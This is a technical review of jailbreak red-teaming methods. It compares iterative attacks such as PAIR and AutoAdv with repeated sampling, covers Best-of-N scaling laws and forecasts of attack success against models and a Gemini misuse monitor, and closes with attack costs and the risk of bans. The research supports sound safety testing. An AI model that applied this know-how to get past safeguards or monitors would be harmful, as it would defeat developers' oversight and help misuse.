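Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* while testing a safeguard. Their target was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash together with a monitor that screens incoming prompts for cyber misuse. An attempt counted as a success only if the prompt got past the monitor and the reply was harmful. A judge model assessed harm by comparing the reply with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The reply had to be at least as harmful as that answer, so the attacker couldn't succeed by making the request milder.

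The researchers picked 100 harmful requests at random and ran 20 separate searches, or seeds, on each, with up to 10 rounds per search. Before writing each prompt, the attacker model received its history, including whether each earlier attempt had passed the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the model.

They then estimated what repeating the first round would have achieved. If M of the N seeds succeed in the first round, the estimated chance that T independent repeats succeed at least once is

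1 − (1 − M/N)^T

This is the usual formula for repeated tries, with the measured first-round rate in place of p. Kramár and colleagues applied it to each request separately and added up the results. Using the average rate for every request would have overstated the success of repeated tries, because requests differ in difficulty.

Kramár and colleagues found that repeating the first round beat refinement at every number of rounds above one. They then used AlphaEvolve, an automated program for improving code and prompts, to tune the attacker's instructions. This raised first-round success from 20% to 26%, but repeating the first round again beat refinement at every number of rounds above one. When they also showed the attacker a few successful and failed attempts from other seeds, refinement won by a negligible margin. That comparison was biased towards refinement, because each search could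 draw on what other searches had used queries to learn. For their main results, they dropped refinement and used a single round.

Repeats could win only if prompts written with a history worked less often, on the whole, than fresh opening prompts would have, so the history seems to have done some harm. Kramár and colleagues don't explain why. An attacker that sees its failed attempts may stay too close to them, which would fit both the small benefit of examples from other seeds and the loops that Chao and colleagues saw in long PAIR streams. The result doesn't contradict the PAIR paper, which didn't include this baseline.

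### How good the estimate is

Kramár and colleagues calculated the repeat baseline from first-round results instead of running it. Twenty seeds give only a rough success rate for each request. The formula is concave in that rate, so overestimating the rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. On average, the formula therefore understates what repeats would achieve.

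Suppose a request's true first-round success rate is 5%. Ten repeats would then succeed at least once 40% of the time. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 seeds succeeds, in which case the formula gives zero. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the 20 seeds, the estimate is 34%. The figure for refinement is a direct count and has no such bias. Repeats beat refinement even though their estimate tends to be too low, so the finding is conservative.

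Both methods also gave the judge the same number of replies per search, so false positives shouldn't favour either much. The tuning is a bigger concern because AlphaEvolve was improving first-round success, which the repeat baseline depends on, so the second comparison may have favoured repeats. The first comparison came before the tuning, so it doesn't have this problem.

The formula predicts that repeats will never work on requests where no seed succeeds in the first round. A tester would most want refinement to help with these requests, and it could have broken several of them but still lost overall across the 100 requests by doing worse on easier ones.

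The test also covers only one target system, one attacker design and one domain. A monitor that only passes or blocks a prompt gives an attacker little to learn from, and a more capable attacker might have made better use of the history. The result shows that feedback can fail to beat repetition, but not that it usually does, so a tester has to check whether it helps.

### Whether later prompts are better than the first

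If an attack learns as it goes, its later prompts should succeed more often than its first. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using five attacks on 100 HarmBench goals and four small open-weight models. They saved every prompt each attack produced, collected 50 replies to each prompt, and compared the later prompts' success rates with the first prompt's. Only GCG's prompts clearly improved across the models. PAIR's improved slightly, and the other three attacks' prompts mostly didn't improve.

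PAIR is the most relevant of the five because it is the only one that works from the target's replies alone. Beyer and colleagues ran it as a single stream of 20 rounds with Vicuna-13B as the attacker. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR and the unchanged request both succeeded on 12% of goals with one scored reply each. PAIR succeeded on 36% with 50 replies, while the unchanged request succeeded on 31% with 10 replies and 44% with 100, so PAIR had no visible advantage over plain repetition.

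PAIR beat resending the unchanged request on Gemma 3 1B, breaking 44% of goals with 50 replies, compared with 32% with 100 replies. Each rate is based on 100 goals, so its margin of error is about 9 or 10 points. Some of PAIR's lead on Gemma may also come from its opening rewrite, since its later prompts were only slightly better than its first. Vicuna-13B is a weak attacker by current standards, and none of the targets had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

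### Multi-turn attacks on a smaller budget

Cutting an attack's budget is another way to see how much it depends on extra tries. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench goals under two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 interactions (a prompt and its reply) per goal, and the smaller allowed up to 10. The smaller budget also limited attacks to three retries per turn and didn't let them restart after a failed conversation.

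The table shows the share of goals on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5. Each attack normally uses its own judge, so Zhang and colleagues separately counted the successes that three judges all accepted.

| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | All three judges, 50 interactions | All three judges, 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
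| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

X-Teaming prepares several strategies and can start again with another when one fails. Its success rate fell 25 points on the smaller budget by its own judge and 12 points by the stricter count. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy, and its rate hardly changed. Much of X-Teaming's apparent lead therefore came from how much it could search. It still led Crescendo on GPT-5 with 10 interactions, but Crescendo led on the other three targets on the smaller budget by the stricter count.

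These results don't isolate the effect of feedback, because all five attacks can respond to a failed turn. Zhang and colleagues also changed the restart rule along with the budget, so the ban on restarts may explain part of X-Teaming's loss. Crescendo's stable rate may mean only that it rarely needed more than 10 interactions.

Zhang and colleagues' component tests address more directly whether feedback helps. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced one part of the attack at a time with the equivalent part from another attack. Changing the prompt writer made the most difference. The two best prompt writers, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, compose each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading the replies may explain the lead. This is some evidence that feedback within a conversation helps,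 but the prompt writers also differ in other ways.

Changing how an attack revises a failed message had a smaller effect, even though that step most resembles a round of iterative probing. Still, combining Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5, the combination succeeded on 38.7% of goals, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. It did worse than Crescendo alone on the remaining two targets, both Claude models. The rules for revising and retrying changed together, so the gain can't be credited to better revisions alone.

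Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attack needs a list of strategies. They ran each of two attacks up to 15 times, dropping a goal once that attack had achieved it. One used X-Teaming's prompt writer with a new strategy from a prepared list in each run. The other used Crescendo's prompt writer with the same strategy every time and relied on randomness to vary the wording. The Crescendo attack achieved most of its goals in the first few runs, the X-Teaming attack caught up gradually, and the two ended with similar success.

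The prepared list made the opening messages slightly more varied, but the difference shrank over the conversation. Repeated sampling of one strategy therefore gave about as much useful variety as planning. Both attacks used the target's replies within each conversation, so the test is evidence that a strategy list is unnecessary, but it isn't evidence against feedback.

### AutoAdv's missing baseline

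Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, report what looks like a much larger benefit from adapting. Their attacker model reads each refusal and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests with up to five turns and on 35% with one. They attribute the difference to the attacker adapting over repeated turns.

AutoAdv stops at its first success, so the five-turn version had up to five chances at each request and the single-turn version had one. If every request had a 35% chance on each try, five independent single-turn tries would break 88% of them (1 − 0.65^5). Repetition could achieve no more than that from an average of 35%, because differences in difficulty between requests lower the figure. If the same requests succeeded every time, repetition would break only 35%. The reported 86% lies between these limits, so feedback may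 have contributed almost none of the gain or nearly all of it.

Extra turns also give the target a longer conversation to respond to, which might weaken its safeguards even if the attacker had written every message in advance. A full test would therefore need two more versions of the attack, one with five fresh single-turn prompts and one with a five-turn script that doesn't change with the replies.

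In a later version of the paper, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) report a 95% success rate within six turns on the same model, and a 24% improvement over single-turn attacks. If that improvement is in percentage points, as the gain in the first version was, single-turn success had risen to about 71%. Most of the improvement between versions would then have come from the opening prompt, although the set of requests also changed.

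They also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Success fell to 78% without example prompts, 86% without a list of writing strategies, 88% without automatic control of the attacker's randomness, and 89% without a memory of earlier successes. They never hid the target's replies from the attacker and never gave the single-turn version six tries, so these tests don't measure the value of feedback either.

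### Two tests in which feedback helped

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from MT-JailBench's, found that feedback helped when the number of tries was equal. The team tested prompt injection, using an attacker model they had trained for the task. The attacker could make up to three injections in each of 1,187 cases against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. It succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could see its full history and what the target had done, and in 29.6% when it could see neither.

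However, when they replaced the history with one from unrelated tasks, the attacker still succeeded in 36.0% of cases. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the history being relevant. The attacker had learned its task with a history in its input, so it may write worse injections when the history is missing. A real history beat an unrelated one by 2.8 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 4 points for two independent samples. The true margin is probably smaller because both runs used the same cases.

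*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests a different form of feedback, which a broad scanner could also use. The tester has a fixed library of 30 attacks and up to five tries on each of JailbreakBench's 100 goals, and must choose which attacks to try first. The paper compares a fixed order with one that the tester updates after each goal, moving attacks up or down based on their results so far. The table shows the share of goals for which an attack succeeded against GPT-5.2.

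| What the tester knows at the start | Fixed order | Updated order |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates, and the target has no added defence | 77% | 77.6% |
| Past success rates, but the target now has a filter (LlamaGuard) | 19% | 25.4% |
| Nothing, so the starting order is random | 19% | 64% |

Feedback added almost nothing when past results were a good guide, but it more than tripled the success rate with the same number of tries when there were no past results. The gain with the filter is less certain, because results there varied by up to 7 points depending on the order of the goals. This kind of feedback carries lessons from one goal to the next but doesn't refine an attack on a particular goal, so we can infer little from it about PAIR or TAP. But a tester can use it to learn from replies while keeping a fixed set of prompts.

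### When feedback should help

Feedback can help most on goals that blind retries don't achieve. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on each blind try. Ten tries would succeed 89% of the time. If feedback doubled the chance to 40% on every try after the first, ten tries would succeed 99% of the time, a gain of only 10 percentage points. Now suppose that fresh opening prompts never work on a goal, but feedback raises the chance on each later try to 2%. Ten tries would succeed 17% of the time, while blind retries would always fail.

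An average over all goals can hide such gains, because attacks on easy goals tend to succeed early whether or not the attacker learns anything. This may be one reason TAP's successes came so early in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*. A better test, which none of the studies above ran, would first repeat the opening round until new successes became rare. It would then split the remaining goals at random, refine the attack on one half, and keep repeating the opening round on the other, using the same number of queries for each half.

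Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback matters more on hard targets. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a prompt-injection attacker trained with a second model that gives graded feedback on its attempts. Removing the feedback model reduced performance by only 2.5 points on an easier target. On GPT-5 nano, a harder target, removing both the feedback model and the training reduced it by 19.2 points. How much of that larger drop came from losing feedback is unclear, but graded feedback is plausibly more useful when almost every attempt fails.

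Feedback also helps only if the replies contain useful information, such as a partial answer or a reason for refusing. It should therefore help less against a system with a separate filter than against a model that gives detailed replies, even if both refuse equally often.

Finally, the attacker must be able and willing to act on the target's replies. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeed on more goals, though they didn't measure how much of that came from better use of replies. According to *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), a model can correctly diagnose why an attack on it failed and still be unwilling to write a stronger one. A tester who uses such a model as the attacker may mistake its unwillingness for evidence that the target is robust or that feedback is worthless.

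## How success grows with the number of attempts

Feedback matters most on the goals that blind retries don't break, so a tester needs to know how many goals blind retries can break. The formula for equal chances tends to overstate that number because it gives every goal the same chance of success on each try, whereas real benchmarks mix easy goals with very hard ones. In the studies of repeated sampling below, one try is one query to the target.

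### Easy goals fall first

Suppose a single try succeeds on 5% of goals on average. If each try has a 5% chance of success on every goal, 100 tries break 99.4% of the goals. If each try instead has a 10% chance on half the goals and no chance on the rest, the average for a single try is still 5%, but 100 tries break only 50% of the goals, because they break almost all of the easier half and none of the others.

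The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever difficulty varies. The attack succeeds on the easy goals early, so the goals left for later tries are increasingly hard on average. For a given average chance of success per try, the success rate over many tries is always highest when all goals are equally difficult.

Difficulty depends partly on the goal itself, so goals that take many attempts on one model tend to take many on others. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* ranks the goals for each model by the number of attempts they took, then compares the rankings. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

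### The curve for goals of mixed difficulty

A common way to describe mixed difficulty is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under Beta(a, b), the density of goals with success chance p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The average chance is a / (a + b). A small a means that many goals have a chance close to zero.

A goal with chance p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this probability gives the same kind of curve, with b + N in place of b. So the goals still unbroken after N tries follow Beta(a, b + N), and their average chance on the next try is a / (a + b + N). The share of goals that survive all N tries is the product of the failure chances, one try at a time:

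unbroken share = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Each factor equals 1 − a/(a + b + j), where j is the number of earlier tries. For large j, the logarithm of that factor is about −a/j. The sum of 1/j up to N grows like the logarithm of N, so the logarithm of the whole product falls like −a × log N. The unbroken share therefore falls roughly as N^(−a). This is a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also derive the constant in front:

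unbroken share ≈ Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The table compares equal chances with two Beta distributions that have the same 5% average.

| Tries per goal | Every goal at 5% | Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Beta(0.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 71% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97% | 59% |

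With Beta(0.5, 9.5), goals still unmet after 100 attempts have an average success chance of 0.45% on the next one, less than a tenth of the original 5%. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows more slowly when a is small, as the last column shows, although they remark in passing that it grows faster.

The power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for any single goal but follows a power law when averaged over goals. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law for large N only if the density of goals near p = 0 also follows a power of p. The long-run failure rate therefore depends on how many nearly unbreakable goals the benchmark contains.

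### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Researchers found the power law in jailbreak data before they could explain it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, published in December 2024, tried up to 10,000 randomly varied prompts on each of 159 HarmBench goals. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, plus two defended systems built on Llama 3. The attack eventually broke 89% of goals on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers read every reply the judge had flagged and removed the false positives.

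For most of the models, the success rate closely followed

−log(ASR) = c × N^(−d)

where c and d are constants fitted to each model. When the attack has broken most goals, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the unbroken share, so d plays the part of a in the Beta formula. The value of d was similar for many of the models, while c varied a lot.

The researchers then fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text prompts, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. Similar forecasts to 7,200 tries had an average error of 6.3 points for harmful requests presented as images and 2.5 points for those presented as speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually reached a high success rate.

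Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law; its unbroken share fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack could break every goal on this model within the budget, so no group of nearly unbreakable goals slowed the average decline.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

No forecast is needed within the range that a tester has measured. If k of M tries at a goal succeeded, the chance that N of them picked at random include at least one success is

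1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N tries from M. With 3 successes in 100 tries, for example, 10 tries would include a success 27% of the time. Averaging this over all goals gives the whole curve up to M. The calculation only makes sense for repeated sampling, since in iterative probing the order of the tries matters.

To go beyond M, the tester needs a model of the hard goals. Feng and colleagues try each goal n times, count the successes, and find the values of a and b that make those counts most likely. They then start from the measured success rate and extend it with the exponent a:

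predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

For Beta(0.5, 9.5), where 100 tries break 70.9% of goals, this predicts 90.8% at 1,000 tries. The exact figure is 90.4%.

Tests of the Beta method covered 159 HarmBench goals, three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Using 100 tries per goal, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for a simpler method that applies the equal-chance formula to each goal's measured rate, and so treats a goal with no success in 100 tries as unbreakable. In one case, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of goals against GPT-4.1-mini, while the Beta method predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

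The average error makes the Beta method look slightly better than it is, because the true rate was above 98% in 5 of the 12 combinations, which leaves little room for error. On the other seven, the method's average error was 2.3 points and its largest was 6.1. The method needs surprisingly few goals, though. Its average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 goals to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Which attack looks stronger also depends on the exponent. With one try per goal on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM, but they had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the same judge.

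Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) proposed the same way of fitting the Beta distribution a few months earlier, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They explain why fitting a straight line to the early part of a log-log curve works poorly. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors aren't independent, and some points are much more precise than others. The early slope can also differ from the long-run slope. They recommend giving the hard goals most of the attempts, because those goals determine the long-run curve.

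The method can also fail, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found with a modified version in *Depth, Not Breadth*. On three defended models, their fit gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 tries, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some goals and only rarely for many others, a pattern that a single Beta distribution describes badly. Their fitting procedure also differed from the one that Feng and colleagues used, which may explain some of the error. They drew no conclusions beyond 100 tries. Other testers can also compare their fitted curve with the measured rates, because a curve that misses the data it was fitted to can't reliably predict success rates for more tries.

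### The dispute over the curve's shape

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the power law sometimes gives way to something much faster. They propose

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The value of μ depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest goals have some minimum chance, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum chance of 1%, for example, fewer than one goal in 10,000 would survive 1,000 tries.

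In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B moved to the faster curve under a strong attack, while the more capable GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law. On this account, repeated attempts help an attacker far more against a weak model than against a strong one.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation for its breakdown. Biroli tested open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 goals, with as many as 10,000 tries per goal on some of them. A power law has a fixed exponent, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and showed no sign of levelling off. Biroli therefore replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a goal's chance of success follows a bell curve. That distribution has fewer nearly unbreakable goals, so the share of unbroken goals falls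 faster and faster.

Biroli argues that the exponential stage comes from using a finite list of goals. If the hardest goal on the list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then after a few thousand tries it is probably the only goal left, and the average failure rate falls exponentially because it now depends on that goal alone. When Biroli drew random subsets of the goals, the exponential stage started later for larger subsets. A minimum chance of success shared by all harmful requests wouldn't produce that pattern.

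The choice of judge moved the crossover even more. One judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same replies. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the crossover came at about 100 tries with the lenient judge and beyond 10,000 with the strict one. People who checked a sample of this model's replies agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the strict judge's.

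A third possible cause is a judge that wrongly accepts a small share of replies. Such errors give every goal a minimum chance of apparent success, and Halder and colleagues predict an exponential fall under exactly that condition. They used Mistral-7B, a small model, as their judge, so false positives may have contributed to their result.

Biroli's explanation is well supported for Biroli's data but only plausible for theirs. A strong attack on a weak model raises the hardest goal's chance of success, so both accounts predict an earlier crossover in that case. Biroli didn't rerun their attacks, and most of Biroli's tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which ordinary users of a hosted model can't do. Repeating their experiment with many more goals and a stricter judge would help decide between the two accounts.

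Some independent evidence supports a rising exponent. If the exponent rises with N, a fit to early attempts will underestimate success at larger N. Nine of the 12 predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low, and so were the Best-of-N forecasts for the models with the highest success rates.

The choice between the bell-curve and Beta versions makes little difference to most testers. Biroli fitted both curves to the first 100 tries and extended them to 10,000. The bell-curve version typically misjudged the share of goals left unbroken by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta version by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. If the Beta curve predicts that 2% of goals will remain unbroken and only 1% do, the predicted success rate is off by one percentage point. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how many of the most dangerous requests would remain unbroken.

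### Tries that are really different

All of these curves assume that each try is a fresh draw. If a tester sends a fixed prompt to a deterministic system, every try gives the same result, so the success rate after 100 tries is the same as after one. Results can differ between tries only if the prompt changes, the target's replies are partly random, or a safeguard is itself random.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" measured how much it helps to vary the prompts and the replies. At temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the replies, sending an unchanged request 500 times achieved little more than sending it once. At temperature 1, where the replies do vary, 500 tries with randomly changed prompts succeeded on 3.5 times as many goals as 500 tries with unchanged prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 22 times as many on GPT-4o.

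Copied tries are easy to overlook. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0 had produced 100 near-copies of one attempt in their own experiment. Reading the replies didn't reveal the problem, because each was a genuine answer from the model. The team fixed the set-up, reran everything, and now recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each goal by the number of tries and reporting the median. In their corrected main tests, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low figure doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same refusal every time.

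Even attempts that differ in wording may not be independent. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that near-duplicates, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves of success against number of attempts. A curve therefore reflects the prompt generator and the judge as well as the target. The survey also advises testers to decide before they start which numbers of attempts they will report, since choosing afterwards would let them pick a flattering point on the curve.

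### What one pass can predict about a persistent attacker

A scan with one try per goal measures the average chance of success but not how that chance varies between goals. If the average is 5%, the success rate after 100 tries could be anything from 5% to 99.4%. On Llama 2-7B, for example, Nguyen and colleagues saw no successes with one try per goal but many with 100.

A safeguard's record on single tries can mislead in the same way. In one test on the model Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 100 goals. A safeguard that stopped 99.8% of single tries still let at least one try succeed for 12 goals, about as many as the 10 for a safeguard that stopped 95.6%. These rates imply that about 20 tries succeeded against the first safeguard, spread over 12 goals, and about 440 against the second, concentrated on 10 goals.

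A scanner can fill this gap by trying each goal several times. In simulations with 159 goals, Feng and colleagues found that their estimates of a and b varied widely with 5 tries per goal, improved a lot with 10, and were almost as good with 50 as with 1,000. garak's default of five replies per prompt therefore gives only a rough estimate of how well a target would withstand repeated attempts.

One pass over a large set of prompts is better suited to estimating how badly a model will respond to the worst prompt anyone sends, even if nobody sends it twice. A developer with millions of users may want this estimate, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to make it. The method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends that line to a much larger number of prompts. This forecast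 depends on the prompts most likely to succeed, whereas the Beta method depends on the goals that are hardest to break.

### Where extra tries stop paying

Under the Beta model, halving the number of unbroken goals takes 2^(1/a) times as many tries. That is 4 times as many when a is 0.5, and about 1,000 times as many when a is 0.1. A tester who has fitted a can work out whether many more goals would break with a bigger budget. Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per goal to predict how many it would take to break 95% of goals. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

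In the Best-of-N results, the share of jailbreaks found early varied between models. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the jailbreaks found in 10,000 tries came within the first 100. On the Gemini models only 22% to 30% did, so stopping at 100 tries would have missed most of them.

The judge's errors also limit how many tries are useful. As the easy goals drop out, the chance of a real success on the next try falls, while the judge's false-positive rate stays about the same. With success rates distributed as Beta(0.5, 9.5) and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, the two rates are equal after about 40 tries. From then on, a newly accepted reply is more likely to be a false positive than a jailbreak. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that point comes after about 490 tries. Running more tries past that point is worthwhile only if someone checks the accepted replies.

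A broad scanner who wants to break as many goals as possible gains more by spending extra tries on new goals. In the same example, a try at a new goal has a 5% chance of success, compared with 0.45% for a goal that has already survived 100 tries. But a scanner who does this learns little about how easily a determined attacker could break the hardest goals.

Kazdan and colleagues and Biroli both exclude iterative probing from their models because each prompt depends on what came before, so it needs a separate curve. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran studied four kinds of attack, including one in which the attacker refines its own prompts, and measured effort by computation instead of the number of tries. They fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

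A prober can still use the blind curve as a benchmark. If they repeat the opening prompt 100 times on each goal and fit a Beta distribution to the results, the fit predicts how many more goals another 100 blind tries would break. With Beta(0.5, 9.5), those tries would break about 28% of the goals still unbroken after the first 100. If an iterative search breaks clearly more of those same goals with the same number of queries, the prober has probably learned something from the replies.

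## What a success costs and how to divide a budget

Two attacks that send the same number of queries can use very different amounts of other resources. Sending a fixed template takes one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR also runs an attacker model before each query, and that model processes a growing history of failed attempts. Testers can measure queries to the target, calls to attacker and judge models, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), computation, money, or the risk of getting caught, and an attack can be low on one of these measures but high on another.

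### What each attack spends

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, is an extreme case. An attacker model writes 1,000 prompts for each goal without seeing any replies. The attack tries every prompt on two smaller open-weight models, called surrogates, and sends only the best 30 to the real target. At least one of the 30 succeeded for 99.5% of 200 HarmBench goals on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack uses few target queries, but it first needs 10,000 surrogate replies per goal, each judged separately.

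*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of GCG in which each step evaluates 128 candidate prompts using the target's own weights and then collects a full reply to the best one.

| Attack on one goal | Target replies | Attacker calls | Judge calls | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| One persuasive rewrite | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
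| PAIR, 20 rounds | 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| GCG, 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,280 candidates evaluated on the target's weights |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Up to 30 | 1,000 | About 10,000 | 10,000 surrogate replies |

The choice of unit also affects how far apart two attacks appear. With equal numbers of attacker calls, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 98% of goals against GPT-4o and PAIR on 56.5%. With equal numbers of tokens, PAIR succeeded on only 39%, probably because its attacker uses so many rereading its history. Hu and colleagues conclude that writing many prompts in parallel beats refining one. But Jailbreak-Zero also selects its prompts by testing them on surrogates, which PAIR doesn't do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback.

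### A discount for extra queries

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a metric called ASR_STEP, which reduces the value of a success that took many queries. Their reasoning is that every query gives the people running the model another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The score for a goal is

S − c × (K/N)²

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the largest value of K allowed. The constant c sets the size of the penalty, and Menon and Cheng use 0.2. Negative scores become zero. ASR_STEP is the average over all goals, so a success on the first query scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

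They tested GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20 rounds, and a single persuasive rewrite on JailbreakBench's 100 goals.

| Target | GCG: ASR → ASR_STEP | PAIR: ASR → ASR_STEP | Persuasion: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

PAIR leads persuasion in ASR per goal on Vicuna and Mistral, but trails it on both after the discount. However, sampling error could explain all the gaps in ASR between the two attacks, and the discount itself seems wrong for PAIR.

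PAIR's three ASR_STEP scores are each exactly 0.8 times its ASR, which is possible only if every success was penalized for using the full budget. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR ran all 20 rounds, but under their definition an attack stops at its first success. A success on the third query would then score about 0.998. If PAIR's successes came as early as they did for Chao and colleagues, the penalty would nearly vanish and PAIR would keep its small leads.

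Menon and Cheng treated GCG more leniently. It also ran to the end, but they counted only up to the step that scored best in its own optimisation. The formula also divides K by each attack's own limit, so 19 extra queries take a fifth of a success off PAIR's score and about a thousandth off GCG's. Raising an attack's limit without changing when it succeeds would therefore improve its score.

### The risk of getting caught

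A simple model of detection gives a different penalty. Suppose each try succeeds with a chance of 2%, and each failed try brings a ban with a chance of 5%. On any given try, the attacker succeeds with a chance of 2% and gets banned with a chance of 0.98 × 5%, or 4.9%. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) = 29%

Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. If feedback doubled the chance of success on each try from 2% to 4%, the chance of succeeding before a ban would rise to 45%.

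Under these assumptions, spreading the tries over many goals doesn't help. An attacker who keeps going until the ban gets an average of 0.41 successes per account, whether all the tries go to one goal or each goes to a different one. An attacker who can open new accounts needs about three and a half accounts, on average, to get a first success.

The model discounts late successes more than ASR_STEP does. An attacker gets through 19 failed tries without a ban only 38% of the time, so a success on the 20th try would count for 0.38 of an immediate one, compared with 0.8 under ASR_STEP. ASR_STEP also barely penalizes the first few extra queries, whereas in this model each failure lowers the attacker's chance of continuing by 5%.

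The 5% is only an illustration, and Menon and Cheng didn't test a detector. But a tester with the developer's permission or a private copy of the model faces no bans, so success rates after hundreds or thousands of tries may overstate what a closely monitored attacker could achieve.

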